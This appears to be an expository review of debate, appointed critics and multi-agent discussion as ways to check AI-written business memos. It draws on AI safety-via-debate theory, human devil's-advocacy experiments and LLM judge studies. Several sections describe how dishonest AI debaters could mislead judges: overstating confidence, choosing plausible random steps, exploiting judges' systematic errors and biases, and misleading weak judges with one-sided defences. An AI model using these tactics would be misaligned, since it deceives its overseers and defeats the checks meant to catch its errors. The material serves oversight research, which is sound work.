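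Many forecasts combine several pieces of weak evidence, but a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They expect people to find such debates hard to judge. Alternatively, one side can summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations add up, as costs do, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general. Speed of entry and strain on cash, for example, can't be added together until the owners decide how much of one they would give up for the other.

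When debaters state probabilities, the scoring rule also matters. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. A debater who puts it at 99.99% will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time, so a debater rewarded for each win learns to exaggerate. They propose a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that honest probabilities score highest on average. But applying the rule requires a known answer to compare with the probabilities. A firm enters a country once, learns the result years later, and never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed out.

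Randomness is another difficulty for the halving method, which can check a long simulation if each step follows with certainty from the one before. When the steps are random, Irving and colleagues explain, a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Business scenarios often have this fault even when nobody is being dishonest. If a plan requires five independent events, each with an 80% chance, there is a 33% chance that all five will happen, although no single step looks doubtful. An opponent can reply with an equally plausible story that ends badly. This exposes a weak scenario, but a dishonest opponent could use the same reply against a reasonable forecast, and Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

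A judge can also reward a debater for showing that nobody can answer the question. On the holiday question, one side could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and the other would have to name an advantage that decides between them. The judge must demand a good argument that the question can't be answered, since debate is useless if "nobody can know" always wins. But "nobody can know" may well be the correct verdict on the supplier's prices.

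### Judges with predictable mistakes

When a dispute comes down to one small point, a judge's mistake on that point decides the debate. Random mistakes do limited harm. If judges independently get one small question in ten wrong, a majority of three judges is wrong less than 3% of the time. Making the same kind of mistake every time does more harm, because a debater who notices the pattern can steer the dispute to that kind of question. A judge who gets 10% of ordinary questions wrong could then be wrong in nearly every debate.

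Voudouris, Witte and Akata address this weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the three researchers show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve any bias the jurors share. In their view, the important question is how judges handle the worst claims a debater could lead them to, which average accuracy doesn't reveal.

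Human judges have habits that debaters can exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports 196 trials in which one debater used an argument that relied on a bias. The judges sided with that debater in 121 of them (62%). Judges who based their decision on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the numbers were small. An executive's habits may be even easier to exploit, because colleagues know them and past decisions reveal them. If a chief executive has always favoured growth, a debater can win by turning every question into one about growth.

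### What an objection is worth

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, state a condition that any form of challenge must meet. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X*₀ everything the judge already has, and *M* the debaters' messages. The messages can help only if

*I*(*Y*; *M* | *X*₀) > 0

The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the messages reduce uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows *X*₀. If it is zero, a perfectly rational judge reaches the same verdict with or without the debate.

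By Bayes' rule, a judge updates the odds that an analysis is flawed by multiplying them by the probability of the critic's message if the analysis is flawed, divided by its probability if the analysis is sound. Suppose half of all analyses are flawed, so the odds start even, and a critic objects to 80% of flawed analyses and 40% of sound ones. An objection is twice as likely if the analysis is flawed, so it raises the odds of a flaw to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. The critic stays silent on 20% of flawed analyses and 60% of sound ones, so silence lowers the odds to 1 to 3, or a 25% chance.

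Now suppose the critic has orders always to object. It objects to flawed and sound memos alike, so the ratio is 1, the odds stay even, and the reader learns nothing from the objection itself. Eloquence doesn't help either if the critic can write equally well against a sound memo. The reader can learn only from content that would be hard to produce if the memo were right. If the critic says the trade register lists 9,000 bakeries, and the reader checks and finds 9,000, the odds that the memo's figure is wrong rise greatly, even though the critic had orders to object.

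The starting odds also matter, and a better memo draws a larger share of false alarms. If only one memo in five is flawed, the first critic's objection doubles the odds of a flaw, but only to 1 to 2. With two critics, the judge can multiply the odds by both likelihood ratios only if the critics' messages are independent given whether the memo is flawed. Two independent objections would raise even odds to 4 to 1, but if the second critic just repeats the first, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

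Read strictly, the condition from Chen and colleagues assumes a judge who has already worked out everything that follows from the available facts. A critic who notes that 3,000 ovens at €20,000 each come to €60 million gives such a judge no new information, because both numbers were in the memo. A real chief executive who hadn't done the multiplication learns that the market is a tenth of the stated size. The halving game of Irving and colleagues depends on judges who are limited in this way. A judge can therefore learn something new from an argument if it contains a missing fact or a consequence of known facts that the judge hadn't noticed.

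### Empty competition and premature agreement

Competition between debaters doesn't guarantee that their messages will be informative. Chen and colleagues treat debate as what economists call cheap talk, in which debaters can say anything without penalty or commitment. If both debaters argue with the same force whether they are right or wrong, the judge does best to ignore them, and then neither debater can gain by arguing differently. This is an equilibrium, meaning nobody benefits from changing their own behaviour alone, but the debate gives the judge no information. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst equilibrium an ideal judge makes exactly as many errors as without debate. A real judge, whether a person or a model, may make more, because fabricated evidence and a confident tone can be persuasive.

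Chen and colleagues then consider debaters who want to agree. Suppose one model has found the supplier's old price lists and expects a price war, while the other expects stable prices. If they have to produce a joint statement, they may settle on "some risk of price competition". The judge never hears about the 15% cut, which could have reversed the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal judge who sees only the agreed statement can't do better than one who sees the whole exchange, and does strictly worse whenever the discarded disagreement would sometimes have changed the verdict. The agreed statement can still be better than nothing, but a reader has reason to ask for the objections that came before it.

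Chen and colleagues favour a third arrangement, in which both debaters earn a reward for the information they add. In their theory, it ranks above consensus, and consensus ranks above competition. But they evaluate competition at its worst equilibrium and the other two at their best, which makes the ranking less decisive. They accept that competitive debate can also reach an informative equilibrium, as it seems to have done in some experiments where models debated before a judge. Nobody can directly measure how much information a message adds about an unknown answer, so their working version relies instead on instructions to cooperate, statements of confidence and software that checks whether each quotation appears in the source.

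The quotation check could also help when debaters compete. A debater with no genuine passage to quote can't imitate one who has a genuine passage, so the judge can now tell their messages apart. It would be sensible to require a source for every disputed figure before the oven maker's chief executive hears any debate.

### Discussion that leaves beliefs where they were

Discussion among models has no judge to inform, so it can help only if the models improve one another's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, in a simple theoretical version of such a discussion, the answers don't improve on average.

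In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. It then sees its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and adds one unit of weight to an answer for each agent that gave it. Suppose five agents all see one another, and each starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which changes each agent's weights to 9 and 6 and leaves its chance of being right at 60%. If four answer correctly, that chance rises to 67%, and if only two do, it falls to 53%. These changes cancel out on average, so the chance of being right is a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its present value.

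If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote without any discussion is right 68% of the time. After one round of discussion, their vote is right slightly less often, about 67.5% of the time, because all five have reacted to the same set of answers. Choi and colleagues also found that the average accuracy of real models stayed roughly the same from round to round on seven standard tests.

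The theorem requires that an agent's belief in the right answer equal the average belief of its neighbours. This holds for identical copies of one model that all read one another, but generally not for a group in which one member knows more than the rest. An equally important assumption is that the agents count answers without examining the reasons behind them, so a wrong answer influences them as much as a right one. The theorem therefore covers five analysts who tell one another only "enter" or "stay out", but not an analyst who reads a colleague's calculation and finds a misplaced zero.

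*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that missing ability, called private critique. After reading the other agents' responses, each agent also adds weight to the answers according to its own assessment of the reasoning. If that assessment favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the example with weights of 6 and 4, suppose the critique adds 4 units to the right answer and 1 to the wrong one. The average belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65%. With the same advantage in the next two rounds, it rises by another 3.3 points and then 2.5. The gains shrink because each new round counts for less against the weight already accumulated. If the agents assess arguments badly, discussion lowers their average belief in the right answer.

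*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) discusses the theorem alongside a theory by Hu and colleagues (2025) that makes a different assumption, that the agents' answers reflect some underlying concept. Under this theory, if at least one first answer fits the true concept better than it fits any other, discussion can amplify that answer and beat a majority vote. The two results are compatible because discussion among similar agents with similar information has no effect on average, but one distinctly better answer can spread if the other agents respond to its quality. Yoa and colleagues therefore let a leading model answer alone and consult another only when it is unsure.

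Choi and colleagues also changed the rules for discussion between agents. Accuracy rose sharply when agents kept the right answer once they reached it, but applying this rule requires already knowing the answer. A more practical rule had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, and it generally improved on ordinary discussion by a smaller amount. This rule also preserves wrong majority answers, which is a real danger in strategy because different AI systems tend to recommend the same fashionable options.

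### How many independent opinions there are

A vote helps only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. If *n* opinions have errors with the same correlation *r* between every pair, their average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent opinions. The formula follows from the variance of an average. With independent errors of variance σ², averaging *n* opinions reduces the variance to σ²/*n*. With correlated errors, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, and the formula gives the number of independent opinions that would have the same variance. Liu and colleagues use it in an upper limit on how often a majority vote is wrong, with *r* as the highest correlation between any two agents. For votes it is a guide to reliability rather than an exact measure.

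| Correlation of errors | 3 opinions count as | 10 opinions count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Three models with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.15 independent opinions, and adding more models like them would never bring the total to 1.25. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 count as 1.67. Asking one model that makes different mistakes is therefore better than asking ten more copies of the same one.

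The correlation between critics' errors also determines how much weight to give several critics who agree. Three independent objections that each double the odds would together move even odds to 8 to 1. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and follow a bell curve, the three objections move the odds only to about 2.2 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for a single objection. An executive who hears the same warning from three chatbots therefore learns little from the second and third, unless they support it with different evidence. Discussion before the vote can raise the correlation further.

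Choosing strong models doesn't ensure that their mistakes are independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models that judged whether answers were correct, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. Chen and colleagues found more variety when models looked for errors in another model's work. Always choosing whichever of two models was right would give 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than using the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task. A judge who doesn't know the answer can get that benefit only if the model that is right can show why.

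## Experiments with human groups and appointed critics

Management researchers were running experiments with appointed critics by the 1970s. They often used business cases, which resemble the oven maker's memo more than mathematics or quiz questions do. However, both the critics and the colleagues who had to listen to them were people, not AI models.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

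From 1587, the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. A devil's advocate in a company similarly attacks a plan's assumptions and reasoning, and doesn't have to propose a better one.

Dialectical inquiry requires an alternative plan. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, traces research on the method to a 1969 study by Richard Mason, who wanted managers to notice the assumptions behind their plans and take a broader view of the problem. One team lists the assumptions behind a plan. A second team reverses the most important ones and works out what the company should do if those reversals are true. The teams then debate the two plans using the same data, and the managers decide which assumptions they believe before they choose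 what to do.

The oven maker's memo assumes that the main local supplier will keep its prices unchanged and that speed matters more than the strain on cash. A counter-plan would assume a price war and a shortage of cash, and would probably recommend selling through a local distributor. A devil's advocate could show that the memo has no evidence about prices but still not think of using a distributor. Dialectical inquiry is therefore better suited to finding omitted options.

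Dialectical inquiry also takes more work, and Cosier asked in 1981 whether the extra work was necessary. Field studies had credited it with improving strategic decisions, but the benefit might have come from examining the assumptions, which a devil's advocate can do without a counter-plan. A counter-plan can also lead to a worse decision. If the original assumptions were sound, the reversed ones are false, and a group that compromises between the two plans ends up with a worse plan.

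### Results on strategy cases

The best-known comparison is *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986), in which groups of four analysed a business case. Some groups talked freely until they reached consensus. The others split into two pairs. One pair wrote down its recommendations and assumptions, and the other either criticized them (devil's advocacy) or produced a counter-plan from opposite assumptions. In the devil's advocacy groups, the first pair had to revise its proposal and present it again until both pairs could accept it.

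Judges found that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and that dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the decision. This drawback of the other two methods matters in a company, where the people who lost the argument may have to carry out the plan.

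Part of the benefit came from what members already knew. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each four-person group's work with that of its own members. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, tested the methods on middle managers involved in strategic planning, and the conflict methods again produced better decisions.

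Findings from other experiments differ in some details. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, though the groups took longer to finish their plans. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design but had each group run a company in a computer game. Their participants found the debate exhilarating and were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, the opposite of the earlier result on satisfaction.

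Chanin and Simko preferred a game because it does not depend on judges' opinions, but they did not report which companies made the most money. Instead, they measured spending on factories and research, which was highest under dialectical inquiry, and treated it as a sign of long-term thinking. More investment isn't always better. For example, o3-mini invested so much that its simulated battery company lost money. The experiment was also small, with 16 groups of students and 8 of managers spread over four conditions, so each method had only two groups of managers.

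For someone with an AI's memo, the expert approach is a more relevant comparison than consensus. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, an experiment from 1984, describes it as the traditional way of making strategic decisions, in which staff experts analyse the problem and propose a strategy, and the decision rests on their proposal. An executive who acts on a model's memo is using the model as the expert. Schwenk pooled the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, and concluded that devil's advocacy worked better than the expert approach. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. However, Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised the research as showing that both methods had an advantage over expert-based approaches.

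Fjermestad reviewed 52 studies and found that case and field studies in organizations support dialectical inquiry, while laboratory experiments favour devil's advocacy. The field studies involved practising managers with leaders present, and most of the experiments used groups of students without a leader. The managers may have made better use of a counter-plan because they knew the business. But a case study can't show what the same managers would have decided without the method, so the experiments are better evidence that a challenge causes an improvement. The improvement they show is in judges' ratings of plans written by people, and those ratings don't establish that the plans would have succeeded.

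### Role-played and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether it matters that listeners know a devil's advocate has been assigned to disagree. She kept the arguments identical and changed only what listeners believed about the person making them. She describes two such experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In one experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had scripted all the messages that participants read and presented them as coming from the others at the table. In some groups, everyone appeared to agree. In others, one person appeared to argue for a high award, either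 sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in defence of their original position. Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right. She reports a comparison with sincere dissent, so the result doesn't establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no opposition.

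The other experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same prepared objections each time. In one version, nobody knew the advocate's real opinion. In another, the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority. In the third, the group knew that the advocate believed the objections, so the only difference from sincere dissent was that the experimenter had assigned the role.

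Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did equally badly, even the one known to believe what they were arguing. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind, and that a role-player doesn't show the courage of a real dissenter.

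These results seem to contradict the strategy experiments, in which devil's advocacy helped. The procedures may explain the difference. In the 1986 study, the proposers had to revise their plan until the critics accepted it, while Nemeth's participants could read the objections and carry on. Neither task had a known right answer, and Nemeth's experiments also measured how widely people thought, which is useful in planning but isn't the same as reaching the right decision.

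A 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey used a more concrete measure: what information groups sought. The experiment put 201 employees and managers into groups of three whose members either all favoured the same option beforehand or disagreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. People tend to seek information that supports the choice they already prefer. Real disagreement within the group prevented this better than devil's advocacy did, and confidence partly explained the difference.

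*Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement leads to correct decisions. In the experiment, 135 groups of three had to choose among four job candidates. The task was a hidden profile, in which no member had enough information to identify the best candidate alone, but the group could do so by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that began in disagreement did better, even when no member initially favoured the right candidate, and better still when one did.

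An objector can therefore be wrong and still useful, because people bring up new facts when they argue. This works only if someone in the group knows such facts. If the oven maker's sales manager knows the local distributors, a mistaken objection to the subsidiary may prompt the manager to mention them. A chief executive alone with a memo and a chatbot has less knowledge to draw on.

### The pre-mortem and intelligence red teams

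A pre-mortem is meant to draw out criticism without making anyone a dissenter. The team imagines that the plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the technique. Supporters often say it makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

The experiment behind that claim supports a weaker one. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event when asked to treat it as certain than when it was only possible. Whether the event lay in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct. A longer list of possible causes may include more of the real ones, but it probably includes more false ones too.

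Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. Participants used one of several methods to review a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or simply criticizing it did. Lower confidence is an improvement if the plan is bad and people trust it too much, but a mistake if the plan is good, and we can't tell from the experiment which was the case.

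Intelligence agencies have long used such methods, but there is little evidence on how well they work. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraqi weapons, American agencies promoted structured techniques that include devil's advocacy and red teams. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies had not systematically evaluated whether these techniques worked. In a small review of intelligence publications, those that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. That is encouraging, but considering more outcomes does not necessarily make predictions more accurate, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many possible answers.

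Nemeth is sceptical of red teams because their members also play a role they have been given, but she reports no experiment on them. Unlike her scripted advocate, a red team can spend weeks gathering its own evidence, and that evidence can change readers' minds whatever they think of the team's motives.

### Models in the critic's role

A model can produce a list of objections in seconds, a job that would take skilled staff days. In a 2024 study, Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-4 one paragraph about an imaginary business school that had received a billion dollars and planned to concentrate on technology and entrepreneurship. GPT-4 returned 15 objections, including that courses built on current trends would soon be out of date, that investing in students' startups raised ethical problems, and that an unconventional school might have difficulty with accreditation. The researchers considered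 these reasonable and like what an expert might say. The example is an illustration rather than a test, because the plan contained no known errors to find and nobody had to decide anything after reading the list.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 120 small groups. Each group read profiles of eight criminal defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI system and discussed the case in a chat. In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the chat as a devil's advocate. Depending on the condition, it opposed either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and it either raised three short objections at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

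Of the four versions, only the advocate that opposed the AI's prediction and replied throughout improved accuracy significantly. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), which for right-or-wrong answers is at most about 7 percentage points. Because all four versions were compared with ordinary discussion, there was a fair chance that one would look this good by luck. Advocates that opposed the majority made no significant difference, but the direct comparison between opposing the AI and opposing the majority also fell just short of significance.

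The AI system was also unusually poor. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of its training data. It was right in about 56% of the cases the groups saw, so an advocate told to oppose it was right in about 44%. Against a better system, the same advocate would be wrong more often. The advocate also didn't help much where the system was weakest. Most of the gain came on the kinds of defendant in the training data, and no advocate significantly reduced the groups' reliance on wrong predictions. Chiang and colleagues point out that the advocate knew nothing about the training data. With that knowledge, it could have told the groups which predictions to distrust.

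Groups with the most effective advocate rated their own performance lowest of the five conditions, though still at 4.1 out of 5. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups with no advocate. Participants complained that the advocate repeated itself or asked about facts that weren't in the file, and some decided to ignore it.

Satisfaction changed in the opposite direction in an experiment on groups with unequal rank. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, formed 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. The seniors could decide whether the junior received part of the payment, which gave the junior a reason to keep quiet. The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to sign a contract with. The seniors were told to favor stability and the junior to favor ambitious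 choices. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o added a counterargument about every eight messages.

When the model was present, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, with increases among both juniors and seniors. The juniors' sense that they could speak safely rose from 3.7 to 4.1, but this was not statistically significant, and a study with only 12 juniors could easily miss a moderate effect. One junior said it helped that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior found the model a useful trigger at first but later tended to ignore it. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment does not show whether the decisions were any better.

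The largest improvement in accuracy comes from a system that used devil's advocacy as only one of its methods. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile hiring task, in which each member's information pointed to a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not know the candidates' ratings. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate was 32.6% without the model and 56.5% with it, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

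Nearly everyone saw a summary and most people saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. The objections may not explain most of the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may have come from helping members who had found the answer to persuade the third. When the model wrote to the whole group, members revealed more of the facts that only they knew about the right candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. When it wrote to them privately, they revealed 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but accuracy rose just as much.

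Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, included a comparison that the other experiments lack. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website on which residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one third of the students reflected on their work without help. Another third worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people a design affects. For the rest, a model used the same approach to raise eight specific objections on behalf of those people. All the students then revised their designs.

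| Second round | Ideas added | Ideas edited | "I reconsidered what makes a design effective" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection without help | 2.13 | 0.53 | 4.00 |
| Written prompts | 0.80 | 1.60 | 5.47 |
| Model as critic | 1.27 | 1.93 | 5.47 |

The students who had a page of question prompts or a model as critic edited far more than those who reflected alone, and the difference between prompts and critic was not significant. The model's advantage was that its objections were specific. One objection was that old people might not use a smartphone, and one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed callers to the city's call centre. Three students who had only the prompts neither added nor revised any ideas, and one of them said it would take a day or two to work out exactly what the conflicts looked like.

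The students' ratings of their own finished designs did not differ significantly between the three groups, and Han and Martelaro report no ratings by outside judges, so it is unclear whether the extra edits improved the designs. The students marked about half of the model's objections as useful and a quarter as not useful. Several felt more confident because the model had "tested" their ideas. Han and Martelaro regard this as a risk, since complaints that a model invents for an imaginary pensioner are no substitute for asking real pensioners. The same risk arises when a model plays the oven maker's customers.

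### What a model changes

People who play devil's advocate worry that the group will no longer accept them, and a junior analyst may not want to tell the chief executive that a favourite project will fail. An AI model has no career, so it can object to anyone as often as its instructions require. Csaszar and colleagues expect this to make its criticism more thorough.

But the risk that human dissenters take is also informative. If an analyst stakes a promotion on the claim that the supplier will start a price war, the chief executive can infer that the analyst has a reason to believe it. A model risks nothing by objecting or persisting, so the reader has to judge its objection only on the evidence it offers.

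The models in these experiments were all role-playing, at least when they objected. Nemeth's results suggest that this should have made them weak critics, and an objection is also less informative when the model was told to object. It is unclear whether a model can hold a sincere view. A user can, however, get closer to the conditions of the Schulz-Hardt experiments, in which people formed their preferences before the discussion. The oven maker could give a second model the raw facts without the memo and ask what the firm should do. If that model recommends a distributor, its reasons are worth reading because nobody told it to disagree. If it also recommends a subsidiary, that only weakly supports the memo, because models share so many leanings. None of the experiments with models included this step.

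These procedures are easy to transfer to AI models. Chanin and Simko doubted that companies would find people willing to attack a colleague's plan by contradicting it completely, and proposed that teams swap plans and argue for each other's. A model will do either on request. It will also write the full counter-plan that makes dialectical inquiry laborious for people, and the firm can require the proposer to answer each objection in a new draft, as the groups did in 1986. People still have to read the result, and they have reason not to rely on how the process felt, because the groups that Chiang's most effective advocate helped were the least satisfied with their own performance.

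## Experiments with models arguing before a judge

When two models argue before a judge, experimenters can count how often the judge reaches the right answer, which few of the studies of human groups could do. Counting this requires questions with known answers, so most of the evidence comes from reading tests, mathematics, code and science quizzes.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

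The early experiments used short stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual arrangement. Two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read, and they argue for different answers to a question about it. They can quote the story, and the judge knows the quotations are genuine. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate. A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 took their place. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got good results with models as debaters, and their judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that training models to win also helped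 judges, which an earlier attempt at such training had failed to do.

Much of this success depended on the judge not having read the story. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters helped mainly by finding the relevant sentences. The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included mathematics, code and logic problems that judges could see in full. On these problems, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

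Errors in a strategy memo can resemble either case. The oven maker's chief executive hasn't read the trade register, so a debater who quotes it supplies a missing fact, much as a debater does by quoting a hidden story. The faulty multiplication behind the €600 million market and the leap from the market's growth to the newcomer's sales are both visible in the memo, so the experiments with visible questions are the better guide to those errors. Neither kind of experiment is much help with whether speed matters more than cash, because no text contains the answer. Even for facts, the comparison makes debate look more useful than it would be, since an executive can open the register and the judges in these experiments could not open the story.

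### One critic and an answer in plain view

Elasky and colleagues ran the fullest test of the visible case. They had a weaker judge decide whether a proposer's solution was correct, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. In each of the five pairings, the debater and judge came from the same developer.

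The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of the answers were right, a judge that approved everything would be right 60.8% of the time but would score only 0.378 out of 1.

Debate beat consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer unopposed, on three of the five pairings. The gain was 14.0 points (hundredths) for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and 15.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. For two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, it was 14.0 or 7.3 points, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. There was no gain for the other two pairings, one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and one of smaller Qwen models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on mathematics and gave the judges' scores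 under four conditions.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
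| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

A critique clearly helped four of the eight pairings and made little difference to the other four, compared with seeing only the answer, as an executive reading a memo does. Consultancy is an easier baseline to beat, especially in mathematics, where hearing the proposer defend its answer lowered the judges' scores by 7 to 11 points. The gpt-oss models appear to gain from debate in mathematics only because the defence had misled the judge in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that a one-sided defence often led weaker judges to accept wrong answers. An executive who asks a model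 to explain further why its memo is right may therefore judge the memo less accurately than if they had only read it.

The critique helped mostly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. In the original study's three successful pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. The critic could give judges something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail. It was also free to agree with the proposer, and when it made mistakes, it usually approved a wrong answer instead of inventing a fault. A red team told to object would probably raise more false alarms.

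Extra effort doesn't explain the gain on code. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen judge two independent consultants instead of one, its score rose by about 2 points, which may be due to chance. They did not run this check on the logic puzzles.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check what the critic says.

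They measured the first condition by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of a judge who saw only the answer. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. The critics in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them (they solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of the solutions correctly), so this advantage alone was not enough to produce a gain.

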